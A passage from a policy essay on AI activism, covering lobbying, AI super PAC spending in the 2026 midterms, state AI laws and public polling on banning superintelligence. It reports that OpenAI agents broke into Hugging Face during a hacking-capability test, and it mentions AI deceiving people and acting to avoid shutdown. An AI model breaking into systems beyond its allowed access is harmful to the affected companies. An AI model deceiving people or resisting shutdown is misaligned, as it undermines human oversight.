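A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism* objected that none of the industries in these cases could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers did not regard them as uniquely important to national competitiveness. DuPont's CFC business did bring in only about $600 million a year, far less than AI companies are spending on data centres. Scientists could also measure ozone, and both of DuPont's changes of position followed new measurements. Police could count road deaths. Nobody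 can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way. People disagreed about whether GM food was safe, but shoppers could avoid it at almost no cost while the argument continued, whereas avoiding general AI altogether could be very expensive.

### Where the diffuse interest won

The size of the public's stake does not explain which campaigns won. American drivers had about as much to gain from safer cars in 1956, when Congress did little, as in 1966, when it passed a major safety law. Scandals and discoveries explain much of the timing, but opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban in America, even after a famous accident.

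The diffuse interest won most clearly when the companies that could have blocked a restriction found it acceptable. DuPont had new chemicals to sell, and carmakers could pass on the cost of seat belts. Seed companies depended on GM crops, but European supermarkets did not, and the seed companies had no other way to reach shoppers. No companies were in a position to block the restrictions on cloning. The same pattern helps explain why the public lost the cleaner air that nuclear power could have brought, since utilities and their suppliers could make money from coal instead.

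OpenAI's position is closer to Monsanto's than to DuPont's, so its opponents would need an equivalent of the supermarkets, businesses that stand between AI developers and the public and could manage without general AI. Banks, hospitals and software companies could use narrow tools for many tasks, but a bank that gave up general AI might have to hire thousands of people, while supermarkets lost almost nothing by changing their soya.

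## Lobbying, campaign money and votes on AI rules since 2024

No legislature has voted on a ban on general AI, but AI companies have fought over milder rules, and public filings show who funded many of those fights. If Olson is right, a few companies should supply most of the money against regulation, while supporters of regulation should depend on rich donors or on groups formed for other reasons.

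### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American lobbyists must report their clients and the subjects they lobby on. Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stricter AI rules, searched these reports for mentions of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on these subjects in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. They worked for 1,024 clients, up from 304 in 2022.

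Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups had 5,016 pairings, or 82% of the total, while unions, universities, campaign groups and other non-corporate clients had 1,094. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, had 91 lobbyists, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55.

That ratio is a poor guide to how many lobbyists oppose regulation. Anthropic counts as corporate even though it has asked for stricter rules, and so would a hospital chain that only wants the government to pay for AI scans. The count also includes anyone who mentioned AI once in a year of lobbying on taxes. The search missed anyone who lobbied for data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form. The Financial Times did its own count for the first half of 2025 and found just over 500 organisations,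 according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025).

Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first three months of 2026, up 36% in a year. The companies closest to general AI spend little by comparison. Between July and September, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to about $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. All three companies set records, but Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News'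 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

Nvidia is worth about $6 trillion. If a ban on general AI would cut its value by a tenth, its lobbying for the quarter would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a ban by one in 280,000. Nvidia would easily meet Olson's condition for paying alone, so it is odd that the company doesn't spend far more. Perhaps its managers think a ban is very unlikely, or that another $2 million would buy little extra influence.

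Most of the lobbying the companies described concerned narrower questions. Anthropic listed children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI listed tests of its models' hacking abilities and protection from antitrust law when it shares information with competitors. Olson expected single industries to do best in quiet negotiations like these.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that digital companies and their trade groups were spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. The estimate covers every digital subject, from advertising to AI, so it cannot be compared directly with the American figures.

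### State laws on general AI

California's legislature passed the first ambitious American bill on catastrophic risks from AI, SB 1047, in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

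Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Opponents of a narrow-only policy could make the same objection to a rule based on generality. It is impossible to tell whether his stated reason or the companies' lobbying mattered more, because both favoured a veto. The companies had failed to win over a majority in either chamber, but Newsom could veto the bill on his own.

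A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires companies to publish safety protocols and protects whistleblowers, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly. As passed, it required large AI companies to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state attorney general, and make sure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

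Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing competing bills in Illinois. The bill OpenAI supported would have shielded developers from liability for some disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, while the one Anthropic supported would have required developers to publish safety plans. Illinois has since passed its own law. The three states' laws require disclosure and audits, and none bans companies from building general AI.

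Peltzman's theory predicts roughly this kind of compromise. SB 1047 would have required more of companies, but it failed, and even that bill would have let them keep building general systems.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as a small part of President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

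Once people noticed the ban, an unusually broad group opposed it, including left-wing senators such as Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives, and Steve Bannon, a populist who once advised Trump. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but the deal fell apart after Bannon and others complained to her office. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

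Senators were much more divided than the vote suggests. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone realised during the night that the ban did not have enough votes. After that, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

A ban on state AI laws is a clear case of what Wilson called client politics, since a few companies would gain a great deal and most voters would hardly notice. The proposal did well while few people knew about it and collapsed within weeks once more people did. The public did not have to organise from nothing, because officials who opposed the ban already had offices, staff and an audience. Governors wanted to keep their own powers, and Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, did not want Congress to undo a law she had just helped pass to protect children.

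They also only had to block a proposal, which is easier than passing one. The companies would have the same advantage against a proposal to allow only narrow AI, because its supporters would have to get a bill through both chambers and past the president.

The companies kept trying after the vote. Trump asked Congress to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. In December 2025 he signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI. Popular Information reported that a leaked draft of the order had drawn on a memo from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

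### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. The first large network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It favors light regulation and federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides the states' own AI laws. Its Think Big arm supports Democrats, and its American Mission arm supports Republicans.

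Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the Leading the Future network $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker built on election filings, lists $80.8 million in donations to the network, 93% of it from these four people. In April 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Pledges may explain part of the difference, and the network also has a non-profit arm that does not have to name its donors.

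Public First, the rival network, launched a few months later under two former members of Congress, one from each party. It wants AI companies to be more open about their systems and opposes preemption. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave money on condition that the non-profit not spend it on elections. But if Anthropic pays for a group's research and issue advertising, the group can save its other donors' money for elections, which weakens the condition.

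### How much the networks spent

Journalists have published very different totals for the two networks, mostly because they counted different things. TechCrunch put Leading the Future's spending on primaries at $27.4 million (cited in UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). The network spent about another $10 million on the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The sum, about $37.4 million, almost exactly matches the total that Citation Needed found in election filings.

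Bloomberg's count, published by NDTV Profit, is much higher, at $54 million or more. Leading the Future raised $80.8 million and had just over $20 million left after the election, so it must have spent about $60 million in total. The filings cover only spending for or against particular federal candidates. The rest probably went on staff, polling and state races, including more than $2 million of advertising for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida.

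| Total | Whose spending | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future | Primaries | TechCrunch, in UA.News |
| $37.3 million | Leading the Future | Direct spending on federal candidates | Citation Needed |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | Midterms, counted more broadly | Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First | Midterms, by its own count | Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit |
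| $50.7 million | Both networks | Primaries | The Intercept, in Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

Public First's own figure of $63 million needs more caution. If all AI super PACs spent $79 million on federal candidates and Leading the Future spent $37.3 million of that, the others spent about $42 million. At least a third of Public First's total must therefore have gone to something else, perhaps advertising about AI policy with no appeal to vote for anyone.

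*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Politico, 2026) reports still larger sums from individual donors: $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans. Less than half of this money went to Leading the Future, and the rest went to other political causes, mainly Republican ones. Meta also set aside $65 million for state candidates friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Comparing only the two networks therefore makes the sides look more evenly matched than they were.

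The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had routed more than 90% of their spending through new companies registered in Delaware (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If the complaint is right, the groups' official filings show which candidates the money was meant to help but not who ultimately received it.

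### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. He was running in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, and the winner of that primary was almost certain to go to Congress. The network spent $8.2 million against him, according to filings. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Bloomberg, or $13.2 million, according to filing totals that HR NEWS (2026) cites.

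Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%. Leading the Future could claim it had beaten a prominent supporter of AI regulation, and Bloomberg called the win perhaps its highest-profile achievement.

But Lasher also had endorsements from the governor, the retiring congressman and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million to support him. He campaigned on AI safety too, so the industry had not replaced a critic with an ally. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as the candidate AI companies feared. One race can't show whether he would have done better or worse without the attacks.

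The attack may have been aimed at other politicians as much as at Bores. A state legislator who sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. If so, the money's main effect would be to keep bills from being introduced, which can't be measured by counting votes.

Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to Bloomberg. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the network in October. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Olson's theory treats a company as a single actor, but OpenAI had employees who disagreed with Brockman, its president, and could embarrass him.

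### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the November election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Reported totals for the network's spending on Graham are more than $4.1 million (Bloomberg), $4.8 million (Politico and TechCrunch) and $5.2 million (the filings tracker). The highest figure is probably the most complete, since super PACs keep reporting spending until a campaign ends.

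Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Trump had won the state by 18 percentage points two years earlier. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson said her defeat proved that supporting data centres could not help a candidate.

He was claiming too much. Most of the money arrived in the final weeks, when Graham was already in trouble, so comparing spending with results would make the advertising look useless even if it had won her some votes. Republicans were also losing almost everywhere. Voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. The main super PAC supporting Republican Senate candidates spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its most expensive races.

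AI did play some part. Many voters expressed unease about it in exit polls, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Stan reported. But a data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills, which gives them a concentrated interest in stopping it, much like people who lived near a proposed nuclear reactor in the 1970s. Someone could therefore vote against a data centre without having any opinion about superintelligence.

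### Safe seats and winning records

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85%) had won when Bloomberg made its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten (59%) won. By win rate, Leading the Future looks far more effective.

A group can achieve such a record without changing any results. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance, it should expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if it spends nothing.

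Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, was the model for Leading the Future. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

AI groups avoided competitive general elections even more. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to these races. Public First had spent nothing on general elections until a few days before his analysis appeared.

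A win in a safe seat can still show a group's influence if the group helped its candidate win the primary, which is the real contest in a district that reliably elects Republicans. Leading the Future promised to support three candidates in contested primaries for such seats in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. But Trump had already endorsed two of the three, which probably helped them more than the group's money did. One of those two, Aaron Flint of Montana, lost in November even though the seat was considered safe.

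Most voters who saw the advertisements would not have known they concerned AI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies. In Texas, Leading the Future praised a Republican as a "Trump Conservative". If these candidates won because of the advertisements, they won on other subjects, so their victories are not evidence of public support for lightly regulated AI.

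The money also doesn't guarantee a politician's vote. Donalds endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future paid for his advertising. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats the group helped most, wants federal "guardrails". A donor may still get a meeting with him when Congress is drafting a bill, and a small change to a definition could be worth more to an AI company than the entire cost of the campaign.

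The networks disagreed about who should oversee AI companies and how strictly, but neither campaigned to ban highly capable general systems. The election was therefore not a vote on a narrow-only policy either.

### Concentrated money for a diffuse benefit

Public First says it spent more than the most prominent group on the other side, even though the safety it campaigns for would benefit everyone. A simple reading of Olson, in which only concentrated interests have money, would not have predicted that.

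Public First Action's funding fits Olson's full argument better, because Anthropic alone supplied half of it. A million donations of $80 each would have been much harder for him to explain. The funding fits Marwell and Oliver's point about unusually committed donors better still.

Anthropic may also have a commercial motive, like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory. It competes with OpenAI in selling general AI, and it might gain from rules that it can meet more cheaply than its rivals can. The donations alone do not show whether Anthropic wants safety, an advantage or both, because it could fund the same advertisement for either reason.

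Money was also much more evenly divided in the election than in lobbying. One donor can match a rival network within a day by giving $20 million, but matching the corporate presence in Washington would take thousands of lobbyists working for years on subjects that few people outside the industry follow. Supporters of regulation may therefore do well in public fights, as they did over the ban on state laws, but worse when officials write the detailed rules.

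A campaign for a narrow-only policy could not count on the same money. Anthropic sells general models and would lose most of its business under a strict version of the rule. Without Anthropic's money, Public First Action would have raised about $40 million, half as much as Leading the Future, and nobody knows how many of its other donors want a ban. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives founded in June with support from union members and AI safety researchers, depends less on AI companies. It spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates in the midterms, and both lost. It wants stricter rules but did not campaign for a ban on general AI either.

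## Surveys and experiments on whether the public would mobilise

Pollsters, unlike the rival super PACs, asked voters about banning general AI, and most of the Americans they questioned favoured some kind of ban on superintelligence. But agreeing with a pollster takes almost no effort, and a woman who wants superintelligence outlawed may still vote on the price of petrol and never write to her senator. Her behaviour would fit Olson's theory, which predicts only that she won't write. Whether the public would mobilise depends less on how many people support a ban than on how highly they rank it and what they would do about it.

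### How many people want a ban

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, released the best-known poll in October 2025. The pollsters told 2,000 American adults that "superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought companies should either never develop superhuman AI or wait for proof that it is safe and controllable.

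That figure combines people who want different laws. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said superintelligence should never be developed and 34% would allow it once it is confirmed safe. The second group wants something like Aguirre's conditional ban rather than a permanent one.

A strict narrow-only policy would also forbid general systems that merely match people, which the survey called "expert-level AI". Fewer respondents wanted to go that far. Only 17% opposed ever developing these systems, and another 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety.

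*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, puts support for developing superhuman AI under current conditions at 16%. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, so roughly 11% were content to leave it to normal business decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, included that 11% when he claimed in an institute press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

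Opposition to developing superhuman AI under current conditions was strongest among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can do, at 72%, compared with 49% among low scorers. The quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects whether someone has heard the arguments for worrying about AI. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less worried, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

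### What people choose when pollsters offer an alternative

Polls in 2026 offered a wider range of choices. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked about prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, made voters choose between two policies at a time. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about Sanders and Casar's bill, and Common Dreams published the result. CNBC's poll, reported in UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, mentioned the risk of falling behind China.

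| Poll | People asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same voters | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
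| Data for Progress in Common Dreams, September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Sanders and Casar's bill | 68% for, 25% against |
| CNBC in UA.News, October | 1,000 registered voters | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue |

The June poll is the most useful for judging a narrow-only policy. In it, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. But when the same voters could choose mandatory standards instead of a ban, only 21% chose the ban, which in that question was broader and covered anything more powerful than today's systems. Even so, many voters seem to want a ban only if the alternative is doing nothing. A politician could satisfy most of them with the sort of compromise Peltzman expected.

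The institute found the same effect with data centres. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one under no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative had safeguards.

CNBC's poll found less support for restriction than Data for Progress's poll, perhaps because it mentioned China. The rest of the wording and the samples also differed, so the 16-point gap doesn't measure the effect of mentioning China. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted companies to continue and 27% wanted a pause.

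None of these polls specified how a ban would affect new medicines or growth, and none included narrow tools as a replacement for general AI. The Future of Life Institute's first survey came closest, but its questions covered benefits and dangers separately. Bryson Gillette found that 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 64% considered the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to. At least 47% must have accepted both reasons, but no question required them to choose. A harder question would be whether they would still want a ban if narrow tools could deliver only half of the new treatments, since Jones's acceptable risk depends heavily on that share.

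People seem comfortable with narrow tools under supervision. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about medical scans, 81% wanted to rely on both an AI and a human. This does not show that they would trade a general assistant for a set of narrow tools. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. A rule that took away today's assistants would probably be much less popular than one that stopped more powerful successors.

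### Did the Hugging Face break-in change opinion?

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Wilson's theory suggests that an incident like this should make the public easier to organise.

Concern was rising before the break-in. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In NBC's exit poll for the November election, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reported.

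The apparent further jump between the Quinnipiac and NBC polls may reflect their different questions. Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, while NBC asked about society, which people tend to be gloomier about. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

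Support for restriction hardly differed before and after the break-in. The February poll on superintelligence found 69% in favour, and the September poll on Sanders and Casar's bill found 68%. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from April, reports that 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. In the autumn, Quinnipiac found nearly three-quarters leaning towards such candidates, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Because support was already so high, the break-in may have made supporters feel more strongly without adding many new ones, which a yes-or-no question would not show.

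Hacking worried people most in the October poll, with 73% seeing a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems, while only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Campaigners had hoped that people would see the break-in as a warning of something worse, but these answers suggest that most did not yet see it that way.

Isolating the effect of the break-in would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after July, and even then, other news at the time, such as data-centre disputes and warnings from AI researchers, could have affected the answers. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of AI opinion surveys, warns that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. Differences by age, for example, vary between polls. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared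 with 41% of those under 35, but in the October poll, Americans under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society.

### How highly voters rank AI

Exit polls cover the vote people have just cast, so they show more about priorities than ordinary surveys do. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit polls, 23% said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, though a voter could call any number of issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

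NBC asked voters to choose the single most important problem facing the country from six options that did not include AI, so the poll doesn't show how many would have picked it. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%, as Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports. Navigator, a Democratic polling project, found that the share ranking AI among the most important issues had risen rapidly from 7% to 21%, though most people still had other priorities.

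Survey questions about data centres are also a poor substitute for questions about general AI. In August, academics asked 1,000 American adults to explain their opposition to local data centres in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of being replaced by AI as well as for energy prices. The August answers support his point about energy prices better than his point about replacement.

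The academics also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology. That doesn't prove the issue won votes. Many Democrats campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked.

### What would make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which arguments would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans then answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly chosen messages each time.

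Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall and only fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, so they cannot call everything important. But it only ranks the messages. One of the 18 would come top even if all were useless, so the scores cannot predict how many people would sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say. One badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental-health score, and a better sentence about extinction might have raised the extinction score.

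A 2026 British trial by the Social Change Lab, a research group, came closer to measuring action. It measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index that gave environmental harms 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction also came last in the American test, which makes that result more believable. Job losses did much worse in Britain than in America, although the American test did not include an environmental message. Signing a petition that a researcher has just shown you is far easier than giving money or going to meetings.

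Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail to persuade because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have experienced nothing similar. They accept that nobody has tested these explanations directly on AI. Nuclear war is a possible counterexample, because *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, did affect public opinion. They reply that people had already seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI could become more persuasive after a disaster that people see for themselves, though a break-in at a software company probably did not feel like such a disaster.

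Marwell and Oliver argued that a few unusually committed people can carry a campaign. If so, a message's average appeal may be the wrong thing to measure, because a message that deeply moves one person in 100 could achieve more than one that slightly worries everybody.

Some of these people may be easy to find. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but the survey predated the break-in and the 2026 fights over data centres. The researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes, then picked out five whose members worried about AI and tended to take part in politics.

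One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", contains an estimated 20.2 million people. They use AI keenly, protest more than average and fear for their own jobs. Another group, the "World Guardians", contains an estimated 31.2 million. They tend to vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations, but feel fairly safe in their own work. They resemble the people for whom a donation makes sense because they care about other people's lives. Together the two groups make up about a tenth of adults in the five countries. The survey shows that politically active people worry about AI, but not that they would choose it as a cause over those they already support.

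### Why prevention wins few votes

Voting is the easiest way for a large group to act, but voters may reward politicians more for responding to harm than for preventing it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared presidential voting in American counties with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes when the government spent money on disaster relief but not when it spent money on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

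A ban on general AI would be an extreme case of preparedness, because a senator who voted for it could not point to the catastrophe it had prevented. Politicians who neglected prevention also could not make up for it with relief afterwards, since an extinction would leave no one to receive it.

The comparison between disaster preparedness and a ban on superintelligence has limits. People receive relief money themselves, while preparedness grants mostly go to officials, so voters may have failed to reward preparedness because they had never heard of it. They would hear about a ban on superintelligence. People also sometimes vote to prevent harm they only expect, as they did in November when they rejected proposed data centres, though in that case they could picture the noise and the electricity bill.

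### Would fear for jobs carry over to catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with concerns about jobs and children, then steer the resulting laws towards catastrophic risks. Public anger about chatbots that harm teenagers could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which might also catch a system that could cause a catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They also warn that legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls.

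Even in the optimistic account, public pressure stops short of a ban on general AI, and each worry has a less drastic remedy. A parent may be satisfied once children can no longer use the chatbot. A family that opposes a data centre gets what it wants if the company builds it in another state, even though the company can train the same model there.

Workers have more in common with people who fear catastrophe, but not all of them do. A narrow translation program can take a translator's job, and a policy that allows only narrow AI would leave that program legal. The translator might prefer a law that requires human translators, or money to retrain. An office manager who schedules staff, settles disputes and negotiates with suppliers has more to fear from general AI, because no single narrow tool does all of that. A cap on future systems would protect the manager's job as long as today's assistants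 cannot already do it.

Campaigners could warn about both job losses and catastrophe. In experiments with about 10,800 people in America and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This does not show whether worry about jobs makes people support a rule against catastrophe. A pollster could test that by showing people a message about jobs, telling a random half of them that narrow software could still replace workers, and then asking everyone whether they support a cap on general AI.

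## The alliance for restriction: its members and its disagreements

Olson expected large groups to act mainly through organisations that exist for some other reason. A parent worried about chatbots or a translator worried about work, for example, may already belong to a church, a union or a campaign group. The Future of Life Institute has been recruiting such organisations since 2025 and has gathered an unusually broad alliance. Its members agree that AI companies have too much freedom, but they agree much less about what the law should forbid. Neither of the declarations they have signed calls for a narrow-only policy.

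### Two declarations and an assembly

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the right-wing media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of 22 October, and the institute later counted 134,015.

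Signers can read the Statement in very different ways. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, sees it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. People who want superintelligence outlawed forever can also sign if they expect scientists never to agree that it is safe. This vagueness helps the institute collect signatures, but it postpones the argument over who decides when the conditions have been met.

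In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in secret at a hotel in New Orleans. None knew who else was coming until they walked in, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, union officials, progressives who had once drafted Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's MAGA movement. The group agreed on a set of principles, which the institute published in March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

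*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. The institute's announcement, Hardin's (2026) *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, also gives 33, but an AFP report published by TAG24 as *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* gives 34.

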